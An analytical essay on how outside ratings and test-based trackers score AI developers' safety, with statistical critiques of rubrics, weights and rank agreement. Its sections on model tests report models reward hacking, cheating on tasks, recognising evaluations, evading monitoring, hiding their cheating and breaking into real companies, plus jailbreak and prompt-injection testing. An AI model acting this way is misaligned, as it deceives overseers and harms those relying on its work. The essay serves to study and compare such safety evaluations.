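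In the latest edition, from December 2025, the average fell to about 40. The researchers had added new indicators and companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the fall does not show how much more secretive any given company became. IBM scored 95 points, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. IBM does not train frontier models, and its score is weak evidence of how it would handle one with dangerous capabilities.

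AI Lab Watch, by Zach Stein-Perlman, covers more than frameworks and gives Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. Stein-Perlman chose the weights himself, so the scorecard is easy to interpret for anyone who knows and shares his priorities, but there is no panel whose disagreements could show which weights are contentious. Researchers at UC Berkeley have also assessed four large developers against a list of risk-management practices, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). They called for better documentation and stronger controls in areas including risk assessment and managing models after release.

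### How objective are the scores?

Outsiders can check SaferAI's scores line by line and find mistakes. The analysts gave Amazon 25 per cent for its coverage of known risks, partly because they thought it had left out nuclear and radiological risks. But Amazon's framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the analysts quote this on the same page. If they corrected the mistake by raising the score one step to 50 per cent, Amazon's total would rise by 1.25 points, enough to overtake Microsoft.

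The published subtotals do not always match the scores and weights either. Meta's scores for three criteria on warning thresholds are 50, 0 and 25 per cent, with weights of 45, 45 and 10 per cent. That gives 25 per cent, but the published subtotal is 33. The study uses special rules for some criteria, so an unstated rule may explain the difference, which amounts to only 0.4 points of Meta's total. Outsiders cannot find such discrepancies in the Future of Life Institute's grades because they are confidential.

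Checking cannot settle which criteria belong in the rubric or how much each should count. SaferAI's criteria come from a risk management proposal that several of the study's authors had written earlier, so a high score means close agreement with their view of good risk management. The analysts set the weights by judging how important each criterion was. The Future of Life Institute's panel also uses criteria from SaferAI when it grades safety frameworks.

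How Anthropic and OpenAI compare on two governance criteria depends on the weight given to each. Anthropic has an executive responsible for its scaling policy but no standing committee to advise management on risk, while OpenAI has such a committee but no executive risk officer.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer | 75% | 0% |
| Advisory committee | 10% | 90% |
| Average with equal weights | 42.5% | 45% |
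| Average with 60% for the officer and 40% for the committee | 49% | 36% |

The study gives both criteria the same weight, so OpenAI is slightly ahead on this pair. Anthropic overtakes it if the officer gets more than about 52 per cent of the combined weight. Either criterion could reasonably be given more weight, since a single officer is easier to hold responsible and a committee is harder to pressure. Someone who thinks a company needs only one of the two could count each company's better score, which would put OpenAI ahead by 90 to 75.

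The ranking is also sensitive to the weights. OpenAI scores higher than Anthropic on identification and analysis but lower on treatment and governance. If governance counted for 15 per cent instead of 25, and the other dimensions shared the difference equally, OpenAI would lead with 33.0 per cent to Anthropic's 32.3. Google DeepMind would pass Meta if risk treatment counted for a little over a third. No such change would bring Cohere near the top, because it is far behind the leaders in every dimension. SaferAI could show how much each company's place depends on the weights by publishing the range of places it takes under different reasonable ones.

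Some criteria also fit certain business models better than others. A company that publishes its model weights, as Mistral does, can score few points for protecting them from theft. In SaferAI's rubric, containment measures and their thresholds make up about 6 per cent of the total. A critic could reasonably remove these criteria for open models, but an advocate of strict security would answer that the score should reflect a developer's inability to contain its model.

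### What the documents leave out

The analysts score what a company has written, whether or not the company acts on it. xAI scores 58 per cent on risk culture, second only to Anthropic, partly because it promises to protect whistleblowers and writes seriously about the dangers of AI. Yet in July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, a document that describes a model and its test results, although it had committed to sharing such results. A draft of its framework had also contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded in tests of cyberattack skills. The final version, published the month after Grok 4's release, omitted them.

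A company can also do more than it writes down. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, a search for risks that nobody has yet thought of, in a 2022 research paper. It scores zero for identifying unknown risks because its framework does not mention the practice and the analysts could not tell whether it had continued. Google DeepMind used to name three internal councils that oversee risk, but its newer framework refers only to an "appropriate governance function". The study lowered the company's score for advice and challenge, though the councils may still meet. Its summary of the company's strengths still praises the councils, apparently based on the older text.

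A commitment may be of little use even if the company keeps it. A developer could set its danger thresholds so high that no model reaches them before release, or hire auditors who know little about AI. The analysts acknowledge that they assess whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. They would need internal documents and data on how well the safeguards work to judge its quality.

The scores also don't depend on how capable a company's models are. Cohere, which has the lowest score, excludes the risk of AI systems acting autonomously from its framework because it considers the evidence immature. Leaving out this risk is less alarming for a company whose models are far from being able to evade human control than for one whose models could do so.

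### Why published promises still count

SaferAI's researchers reply that companies should publicly document the practices in the rubric, because outsiders can't notice when a company abandons a safeguard they can't see. On this view, a low score means that the company's framework, as written, probably describes inadequate risk management, even if the company does better in private.

The law is strengthening this reply. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though it is still unclear what counts as a violation. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must submit frameworks that meet specified criteria. But liability also gives companies a reason to promise less, because "we may test" is harder to violate than "we will test every six months". A rubric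 that deducts points for vague wording gives them a reason to be specific.

It is uncertain how much such scores push companies to improve. Max Tegmark told Axios that the Future of Life Institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", but as the institute's president he has an interest in saying so. Companies may also respond by improving only what they publish, which is easier than changing what they do.

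A legislator can learn a lot from these scores about which companies have made promises that an authority could enforce. The scores are much weaker evidence for an insurer estimating the chance of a disaster, because they don't measure how dangerous the models are or whether the safeguards work. They are most useful when a company changes its framework, because anyone can compare the old wording with the new and ask for an explanation. Anthropic published long arguments for dropping its promise to pause, but the study found no clear justification for the changes by xAI and Google DeepMind.

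## What do scores based on model tests measure?

A company's safety framework is weak evidence of whether its filters stop an attacker or whether its models cheat when a task gets difficult. Testers can measure some of this directly by giving a model a fixed set of requests or tasks and counting how often the filters fail or the model cheats. Three organisations began publishing trackers based on such tests in 2026. The trackers measure different things, so a company can do well on one and badly on another.

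### Three trackers from 2026

FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, launched its AI Security Leaderboard in July. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, followed with its Safety Index on 1 December. Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on the same day.

| Tracker | What it measures | Models | Scoring rule |
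|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | Cost of defeating a model's safeguards | Four flagship models | Average cost of finding one attack that works on more than 75% of the harmful requests in a domain |
| Artificial Analysis | Refusing harmful requests while answering harmless ones | 56 closed and open models | Weighted mean of the two rates, with more weight on refusals |
| Gray Swan | Dangerous capabilities, safeguards and the behaviour of AI agents | Leading closed and open models | Separate results for 17 tests |

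For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks against each model to estimate the cost of an attack. The requests were about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. On xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the attacks worked on more than three-quarters of the requests in at least one domain, compared with 18 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and none on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. From these results, FAR.AI estimates that an attacker using its tools would spend about $58 to find a working attack on Grok and $278 on Gemini.

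For the other two models it can only give a minimum. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, so a tester can estimate the least a search would probably cost, but not the most. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) puts the minimum at more than $14,200. The "hundredfold gap" in its title is between an estimate for Grok and a minimum for Claude and GPT, so the real gap may be much larger. Timm and colleagues also calculated the cost in other ways, which changed the dollar figures but not the order of the models. None of the methods measures how useful the answers would be to a real attacker.

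Artificial Analysis has to decide how much unnecessary refusals lower a model's score, and that choice can change which model ranks higher. Suppose refusing harmful requests counts for two-thirds of the score and answering harmless ones counts for the rest. A model that refuses 96 per cent of harmful requests but answers only 70 per cent of harmless ones gets about 87, while a model with 88 per cent on both gets 88. If refusing harmful requests counts for three-quarters instead, the first model gets 89.5 and ranks above the second, which still gets 88.

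Artificial Analysis' index combines five tests. One is a version of FORTRESS, which pairs every harmful request with a harmless counterpart. Scale AI's *Fortress* reports results for harmful and harmless requests separately, so readers can see whether a model with a low risk score is also overcautious. Readers can't tell this from Artificial Analysis' combined score, though the company also plots refusal rates separately. It publishes the scores on a live leaderboard, where they can change as it adds models.

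For now, the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with weapons of mass destruction. This makes it easier to say what a model should have done. The index leaves out bias, manipulation and data privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgement or context.

Test conditions also differ between closed and open-weight models. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developer's own service, but runs open-weight models itself without safety filters. This is fair for assessing misuse, because an attacker can run an open-weight model the same way. The score is less informative for a hospital that plans to run the model behind its own filters.

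### Who pays for the tests

Gray Swan funds its own public tests, has full editorial control and publishes a policy on conflicts of interest. But it sells private testing to the developers it compares. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers them findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". The chip maker NVIDIA, which also develops models, helped to create 12 of the 17 public tests. One of its models did worst on resistance to hostile instructions, but that test was not among the 12, so the result is no evidence of how neutral those 12 are.

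Artificial Analysis developed the risk categories behind its index with NVIDIA and Microsoft, and lists Gray Swan and Scale AI among its other partners. The computer scientist Andrew Ng has invested in the company, according to a disclosure in *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Because of these ties, agreement between Gray Swan and Artificial Analysis would be weaker evidence than agreement between two testers with no common partners, though the ties do not show that anyone changed a score. As far as its leaderboard shows, FAR.AI has no customers' models to promote. It sent its findings to all four companies before publication so that they could correct errors.

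### Best on one test, worst on another

Google models had the best results on one of Gray Swan's tests and the worst on another. The first test measured prompt injection, which means hiding hostile instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that attackers succeeded least often against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, in 2.3 and 2.5 per cent of cases. The second test measured reward hacking, which means exploiting a gap in the scoring to get a high score without doing the task. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8 per cent, compared with 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7, 4.1 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

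These results are compatible, because a model can ignore a stranger's instructions and still take dishonest shortcuts of its own, and because the figures come from different Gemini models. The figures don't show how often Gemini 4 cheats. Averaging them into a score for Google would mix two models as well as two kinds of behaviour.

The reward-hacking test has only 25 scenarios. Gray Swan must have run at least some of them more than once, because a rate of 0.8 per cent is less than one in 25, but repeated runs cannot make up for a narrow choice of scenarios. If a model always cheated in some scenarios and never in others, a rate of 62.8 per cent would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Another set of scenarios could then easily reverse the order of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, but it would be very unlikely to bring either level with Claude Opus 5.5.

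Other tests of cheating support part of this ranking. The Center for AI Safety's CheatBench gives Grok a cheating probability of 78 per cent, Gemini 75 per cent and Opus 5.5 only 11 per cent, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. But the next lowest score is 39 per cent, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, so any OpenAI model on the list must score at least that, far above the 0.8 per cent that Gray Swan found for GPT-6.2 Astra. Rates differed again in cybersecurity tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 per cent of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

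Some of the differences come from the models' versions, and some from what counts as cheating. The UK institute counts actions that are outside the task's scope or explicitly prohibited. CheatBench covers a wide range of shortcuts, such as finding a hidden answer key or copying someone else's work. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's developers, told IT Brew that instructing a model to do its own work can sometimes reduce cheating. A "cheating rate" should therefore be reported with the task, the instructions and the model version.

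How often a model cheats on tasks may also matter for more serious risks. ITHome's *AI 作弊率测试出炉*, a Chinese news report on the tracker, mentions Anthropic research published in August in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

### Which model stands for the company?

Scoring a developer on model tests means choosing which of its models to use, usually one flagship. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), for example, uses GPT-5 to represent OpenAI and R1 to represent DeepSeek. FAR.AI also tested one current flagship per company. Using one flagship per company treats companies alike and keeps costs down, but it gives a developer no reason to fix its cheaper or older models.

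Suppose Company A's flagship model cheats on 2 per cent of tasks and its small, cheap model cheats on 60 per cent. Both of Company B's models cheat on 10 per cent.

| Rule | Company A | Company B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 2% | 10% | A |
| Worst model | 60% | 10% | B |
| Average by use, 20% of A's use on its flagship | 48.4% | 10% | B |
| Average by use, 95% of A's use on its flagship | 4.9% | 10% | A |

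Ratings of deliberate misuse risk should usually be based on a company's worst model, because attackers can choose which model to use. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) makes this argument across the industry: someone refused by one model will try others, so everyone's security depends heavily on the least secure frontier model available. The same applies within a company that offers several models. The model used for the rating should still be capable enough to help an attacker, though, since an old chatbot that agrees to everything but knows little chemistry adds almost no danger.

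An average of the scores of a developer's models, weighted by use, is better for harms that happen in ordinary work, such as an agent faking its results. It can still mislead if it counts every request equally, because an agent with access to a company's servers can do more damage than one that drafts emails. The best model's score shows what the developer can achieve and may help predict how its next models will score, but it understates the developer's present risk.

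Outsiders can calculate the best and worst scores among public models. To calculate the weighted average, they need usage figures that only the developer has in full. None of these scores covers the internal models that outsiders cannot test.

### Adding capability to the score

A refusal rate doesn't measure how much harm a model could do when it fails to refuse. Concordia AI tries to account for this in its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. The platform covers models from 15 developers in four domains: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control over AI. Concordia gives each model a capability score and a safety score in each domain, then combines the two into a Risk Index. The index is high for a model that can do a lot of harm and has weak safeguards.

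The simplest formula of this type, with both scores on a scale from 0 to 100, would be:

risk = capability × (100 − safety) / 100

In an invented example, model P scores 80 for capability and 90 for safety, which gives a risk of 8, and model Q scores 40 and 70, which gives 12. P is rated less risky because its higher safety score more than offsets its higher capability. If an analyst subtracted safety from capability instead, P would get −10 and Q −30, making P the riskier model. Neither formula is obviously wrong, and test scores cannot show which is closer to the real chance of harm.

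Concordia also uses a comparison that avoids the problem. Its "Risk Pareto Frontier" contains every model for which no other model has both a higher capability score and a lower safety score. If P and Q were the only models, both would be on the frontier, since P is more capable and Q is less safe. A third model with scores of 35 for capability and 75 for safety would not be on it, because Q is both more capable and less safe than that model. The frontier identifies the models that most need attention without ranking them against each other.

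In its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, Concordia found that the highest Risk Index so far had risen within a year by 17 per cent for chemical risks, 31 per cent for cyberattacks, 38 per cent for biological risks and 50 per cent for loss of control. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, had far higher capability scores than other models but about the same safety scores, so a refusal test alone would not have shown this increase in danger.

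These percentages describe test scores, not the probability of harm. The figure for loss of control is the hardest to interpret, because Concordia treats a test of honesty as one of its warning signs. Dishonest models may well be harder to control, but a model could be honest in a question-and-answer test and still resist being switched off.

### Tests that are too easy

A test is saturated when most models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. In a database of AI tests, Stanford AIMS Lab marks *HarmBench*, a set of 400 harmful requests, as saturated based on answers from 81 models. The lab gives the same rating to *XSTest*, which includes harmless requests that only sound dangerous, and to *SimpleSafetyTests*, which has just 100 items, so that one answer changes a model's score by a percentage point.

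All three sets of answers come from HELM Safety, one of the benchmarks that the Future of Life Institute showed its panel. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.87 out of 1 on it, yet FAR.AI found attacks that reliably defeated the model's safeguards for less than $300. HELM Safety sends the HarmBench requests directly, whereas the original HarmBench test disguised them with 16 methods of attack. A high score on the direct version shows that a model refuses people who ask openly, which is useful to know, but few determined attackers will ask that way.

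FAR.AI's leaderboard has a similar limit at the other end of the scale. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both resisted every attack, so the leaderboard cannot show which is better protected. Their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also resisted every attack, so it cannot show whether either company's protections have improved.

Testers can replace an easy test with a harder one, but they can then no longer compare new scores with earlier ones. Artificial Analysis made such a change to its index of general capability when it dropped three tests that the best models had largely mastered. Running some older models on the new tests would restore the comparison, as long as those models are still available.

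### Models that recognise a test

A test result is useful only if the model behaves similarly outside the test. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a non-profit known for its warnings about advanced AI, gives reasons to doubt that models do. It reports that agents explicitly reason about how to fool the grader, sometimes while repeating the instructions that forbid it. It also cites an Anthropic article on how Claude Opus 4.6 showed awareness of being evaluated during BrowseComp, a test of web research. Mazeika told IT Brew that models know about the monitoring and that evading it can be the most efficient way to get their reward. He said the problem was mainly theoretical until recently.

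Asking a model afterwards doesn't reliably reveal whether it cheated. In the UK institute's tests, models often did not report that they had cheated, and they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

The usual worry is that a model behaves better when it notices a safety test, which would make its score too favourable. The score can also be too unfavourable. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into real companies that they took for simulations. A model that does this might behave worse in an obvious test than in ordinary work, and much worse in real situations that look artificial. Testers therefore cannot correct the scores by subtracting a few points from each. If some developers' models are better at spotting tests than others, the ranking may also be wrong.

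### Developers that train for a test

Developers can also improve a score without making the model much safer. Timm and colleagues adapted publicly known attacks rather than copying them, because companies patch the exact versions that circulate widely. Those patches would raise a model's score on a test that used only the published wording. Scale AI similarly keeps about half of FORTRESS private so that the test prompts don't end up in training data.

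Training against a type of attack is different from memorising a test, and customers should want developers to do it. OpenAI trained a model to attack its other models. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that this attacker did better than human red-teamers and that training against it substantially reduced successful prompt injections on GPT-5.6. Testers need attacks that the developer has not seen to find out how far such an improvement extends. Gray Swan's private customers may have an advantage in the comparison it publishes, because they can practise against Gray Swan's attacks beforehand.

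Fixed tests can mislead even when nobody trains for them, because real attackers adapt to what a model does. Zou argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that such tests create a false sense of security. Zou works with Gray Swan, which sells adaptive testing, but the point is sound. ITHome reports that Gray Swan found that models' protections against chemical and biological misuse gradually failed under sustained pressure. FAR.AI left adaptive attacks out of its first leaderboard because they are often more complex and expensive.

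The team also ran 500 attacks per model that experts had helped to design. Of these, 385 worked on Grok and 231 on Gemini, far more than in the random search, so the number of weaknesses found depends heavily on the attacker's skill. But the ten combinations of these two models and five domains ranked similarly under random and expert attacks, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between the success rates. Experts mostly had more success at the same weak points. Two models are not enough to show that this holds generally, and neither set of attacks changed in response to a model's answers.

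### Do safety scores just follow capability?

*Safetywashing* (2024) raised another objection to measuring safety with benchmarks. It compared safety benchmarks with general capability and training compute across dozens of models, and found that many of them were highly correlated with both. A developer could therefore raise its "safety" score by training a larger model, and present ordinary progress as progress in safety. The score might still describe the model correctly, but it would be poor evidence that the company had put any effort into safety.

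More recent results suggest that this is much less true of resistance to attack. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports an R² of 0.097 (a correlation of about 0.3) between capability benchmarks and resistance to jailbreaks, so differences in capability account for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the strongest model at the time on nearly all general capability benchmarks, but behind other frontier systems on safety. Concordia's reasoning models fit the same pattern.

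So the objection still applies to some benchmarks but not all, and testers can check each one by comparing its scores with a capability index. Artificial Analysis publishes a chart of this kind with its Safety Index. A low correlation doesn't guarantee a good test, as *Safetywashing* warns, because random scores would also have a low correlation.

### What a repeated test can do

The best argument for model tests is that they are repeatable. A tester can give two companies' models the same requests and apply the same scoring rule, then do it again with the companies' later models.

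*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) applied an earlier test to newer models, checking whether they would try to persuade people of harmful views, for instance on radicalisation. The newer GPT and Claude models agreed to almost none of the requests on extreme topics, an improvement on their predecessors. Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost all of them, a worse result than Google's earlier one. If a panel's grades had shifted like this, a change in the assessors' standards could explain it, but that explanation is much less plausible here.

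Testers can also try new attacks on older models. When FAR.AI ran its new attacks on both Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, ten expert-guided attacks for biological risks worked on Grok 4.3 and none worked on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many weaknesses as Grok 4.3 or more. xAI had apparently fixed the weaknesses in only one domain, which a single overall score for the company would have hidden.

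The industry consortium MLCommons builds this kind of comparison into its scoring. Its *Jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper* defines a "Resilience Gap" as the fall in the share of acceptable answers when testers add known attacks, and uses the same evaluators and grade bands for every system. A model that gives acceptable answers to 95 per cent of requests normally and 80 per cent under attack has a gap of 15 points. The gap needs to appear beside the original rate, because a model that falls from 60 to 55 per cent has a gap of only 5 points but is less safe than the first model.

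Testing models under identical conditions makes the comparison reliable but doesn't make the test valid. If every model recognises the test, or if the attacks are years out of date, repeating it will produce the same misleading ranking each time. Testers can guard against this by keeping one part of the test unchanged for comparison over time and replacing another part with new, unpublished tasks each round. If a model improves only on the unchanged part, it has probably learned the test.

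## Do different assessments put the developers in the same order?

In mid-July 2025, three outside raters had current scores for the same five companies. All three put Anthropic first, but they did not agree on any of the other four places. Later ratings mostly favour Anthropic and OpenAI but differ about the rest. How strong this agreement is as evidence depends on how many companies the raters have in common and whether they reached their views independently.

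### Ten rankings of five companies

The table ranks Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI only against each other. The July 2025 ranks come from the Future of Life Institute's panel, SaferAI's ratings, as reported by TIME, and AI Lab Watch's scorecard (2025). The December 2025 ranks come from a new edition of the panel's index, SaferAI's detailed study of safety frameworks by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The company scores for the transparency index are in Aigazine's *IBM hits 95 on AI transparency index while industry average drops*. The 2026 ranks come from the latest edition of the panel's index, FAR.AI's attacks on safeguards, and two of Gray Swan's tests, whose results are in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

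| Assessment | Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel (Future of Life Institute) | July 2025 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Rubric (SaferAI) | July 2025 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| One analyst's scorecard (AI Lab Watch) | July 2025 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Panel (Future of Life Institute) | December 2025 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Rubric (Stelling and colleagues) | December 2025 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
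| Transparency (*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*) | December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Panel (Future of Life Institute) | July 2026 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Test of safeguards (FAR.AI) | July 2026 | 1= | 1= | 3 | – | 4 |
| Test of reward hacking (Gray Swan) | December 2026 | 2 | 1 | 4 | – | 3 |
| Test of prompt injection (Gray Swan) | December 2026 | 2 | – | 1 | – | – |

An equals sign marks a tie. A dash means that the testers left the company out or that the news reports give no figure for it. Meta has a dash in all three tests, which is unfortunate because the other raters disagree most about Meta. Google's two very different places in Gray Swan's tests come from different Gemini models.

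Neither the panel nor SaferAI changed its order of developers between July and December 2025, so their disagreement probably comes from lasting differences in what they rate and how they rate it, rather than from chance in one edition.

Publication dates are only a rough guide to whether two ratings cover the same models. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), the December transparency scores are for OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 4. The panel's July grading sheets cover the same models. Its December sheets cover GPT-5 for OpenAI, but not GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5, which came out after the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 8 November.

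### How strong is a correlation of 0.7?

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and it averages 0 for rankings with no connection. If d is the difference between a company's two ranks and n is the number of companies:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

The panel and SaferAI published these scores on the same day in July 2025:

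| Company | Panel score | SaferAI score | Panel rank | SaferAI rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 35% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 33% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 20% | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 18% | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 22% | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7, and eight of the ten possible pairs of companies are in the same order in both ratings. But five companies can be arranged in only 120 ways. One of these matches the panel's order exactly, four give a sum of 2, three a sum of 4, and six a sum of 6, so 14 of the 120 orders agree with the panel at least as well as SaferAI's does. A random order would therefore agree this well about 12 per cent of the time, more than twice the 5 per cent that researchers usually accept.

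All the agreement comes from the two leaders. Among the other three companies, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta, the coefficient is −0.5. Three companies are far too few to show that the raters really disagree, but the coefficient of 0.7 for all five is not good evidence that the raters can tell these three apart.

The coefficient also depends on small gaps between scores. It would have been 0.9 if SaferAI had given Google DeepMind 23 per cent instead of 20, and 0.6 if SaferAI had given xAI 21 per cent. Where the panel puts two companies within 0.1 or 0.2 of each other, as it did with xAI and Meta, a tie may describe its view better than separate ranks. Treating xAI and Meta as tied raises the coefficient to about 0.82.

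The panel's December 2025 edition and the transparency index allow a better test because both also cover DeepSeek and Alibaba, which brings the number of shared companies to seven. The coefficient is again about 0.71, but only about 4 per cent of random orders of seven companies would agree at least as closely. The largest difference is for xAI, which ranks fourth in the panel's assessment and last on transparency. The overall agreement is hard to attribute to chance, but it could still have a cause other than accuracy.

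### Raters that use each other's work

Two ratings can agree because both are right or because both rely on the same evidence. For its July 2025 panel, the Future of Life Institute took the analysis of safety frameworks from SaferAI. It attributes the remaining differences between its scores and SaferAI's to how its reviewers weighted the criteria. Its sheets on existential safety used AI Lab Watch's tracker of safety research. For current harms, reviewers saw results from public benchmarks and from a red-teaming contest on Gray Swan's platform. Stelling and colleagues also cite AI Lab Watch for their finding that Grok 4 exceeded the thresholds in xAI's draft framework.

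The published domain scores allow a partial check on whether the borrowed analysis produced the agreement. Without the Safety Frameworks domain, the panel's averages are 2.74 for Anthropic, 2.11 for OpenAI, 1.81 for Google DeepMind, 1.18 for xAI and 0.97 for Meta. The order and the correlation with SaferAI are unchanged, so the agreement does not depend on that domain's scores. The borrowed analysis may still have influenced reviewers when they graded other domains.

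Raters can also share standards. SaferAI scored developers against texts such as the EU's code of practice for AI and the G7's Hiroshima Process, according to MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025). The Future of Life Institute says its own domains echo principles in both. If the two texts omit an important kind of risk, both ratings may omit it too.

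The most important thing the raters share is probably a preference for disclosure. A transparency index rewards disclosure by design, SaferAI can only give points for what a framework contains, and a panel that reads public documents has little to praise in a company that publishes none. SaferAI gave xAI 0 per cent in October 2024 and, after the company published a draft framework, 18 per cent in July 2025. xAI may really have improved, but its score would have risen in much the same way if it had only written down what it was already doing.

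Such a preference can raise agreement between raters while lowering validity, so checking agreement alone can make worse ratings look better. Suppose a company's score is the sum of its true safety and the rater's own random error, and that these two components have equal variance across companies. Two such raters' scores have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.71 with true safety. If both raters also reward openness, which has the same variance and is unrelated to safety, the correlation between their scores rises to 0.67, but each score's correlation with true safety falls to 0.58.

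Openness and safety probably have some connection, since a company that expects outsiders to read its test results has a reason to test properly. The stronger that connection, the less it matters that both ratings reward openness, but comparing two such ratings cannot show how strong it is.

Agreement between a document-based rating and a direct test is better evidence. FAR.AI's rating is a direct test and gives no credit for documents. The panel stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, eight weeks before FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, so it could not have relied on those results. Both ratings put the four companies they share in the same order, except that FAR.AI ties Anthropic and OpenAI. Only 2 of the 24 possible orders fit that result, or about 8 per cent. The evidence is modest because there are so few companies, but the usual explanations for false agreement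 don't apply. FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of steady investment, and a company that invests in its filters for that long may well also have the staff to write good safety documents.

The agreement is weaker for how models behave when nobody is attacking them. Gray Swan's reward-hacking test ranks OpenAI ahead of Anthropic and xAI ahead of Google, while the panel reverses both pairs. The correlation between the two rankings of these four companies is 0.6, and five of the 24 possible orders would match the panel's at least that closely. A high grade from the panel is therefore some reason to expect strong safeguards, but hardly any reason to expect that a company's agents won't cheat.

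### Scope, measurement and weight

Investors have had the same problem for longer. Several agencies rate companies on their environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct, and fund managers use the ratings to choose shares. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six of these agencies. The correlation between two agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, averaging 0.54. Credit ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's had a correlation of 0.92.

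The researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water use and labour practices, and estimated how much weight each agency gave to each category. This allowed them to split the disagreement into three parts:

- **Scope:** the agencies cover different categories. One may include lobbying and another not. This accounted for 38 per cent of the divergence.
- **Measurement:** the agencies cover the same category but use different indicators for it, and so give different scores. This accounted for 56 per cent.
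- **Weight:** the agencies differ about how important a category is. This accounted for only 6 per cent.

So the agencies disagreed mainly about the facts of a company's conduct rather than about values. An investor who cares most about labour practices can't resolve the disagreement by giving those practices more weight, because the agencies differ on which companies treat their workers well.

Nobody has published a similar calculation for ratings of AI developers, and it would be very imprecise with so few companies. But the same headings help explain why, in July 2025, SaferAI ranked Meta third of the five and the panel ranked it last.

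Much of the difference comes from what each assessment covered. SaferAI rated risk management as companies describe it in their policies. The panel also considered, among other things, past retaliation against employees who raised concerns, lobbying against AI laws, and how Meta's leaders publicly play down extreme risks. In the Safety Frameworks domain, which covers the same subject as SaferAI's rating, the panel gave Meta 1.5, the same as Google DeepMind and xAI. In that domain alone, Meta ranks joint third rather than last, close to where SaferAI put it.

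Differences in what the assessments cover also explain why Google DeepMind ranks lower with SaferAI. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, told TIME that the company does some good safety research but makes few solid commitments. A company spokesperson objected that the reports did not account for all its safety efforts. AI Lab Watch gives research a weight of 14 per cent, and research is one of the main reasons Google DeepMind ranks above OpenAI there.

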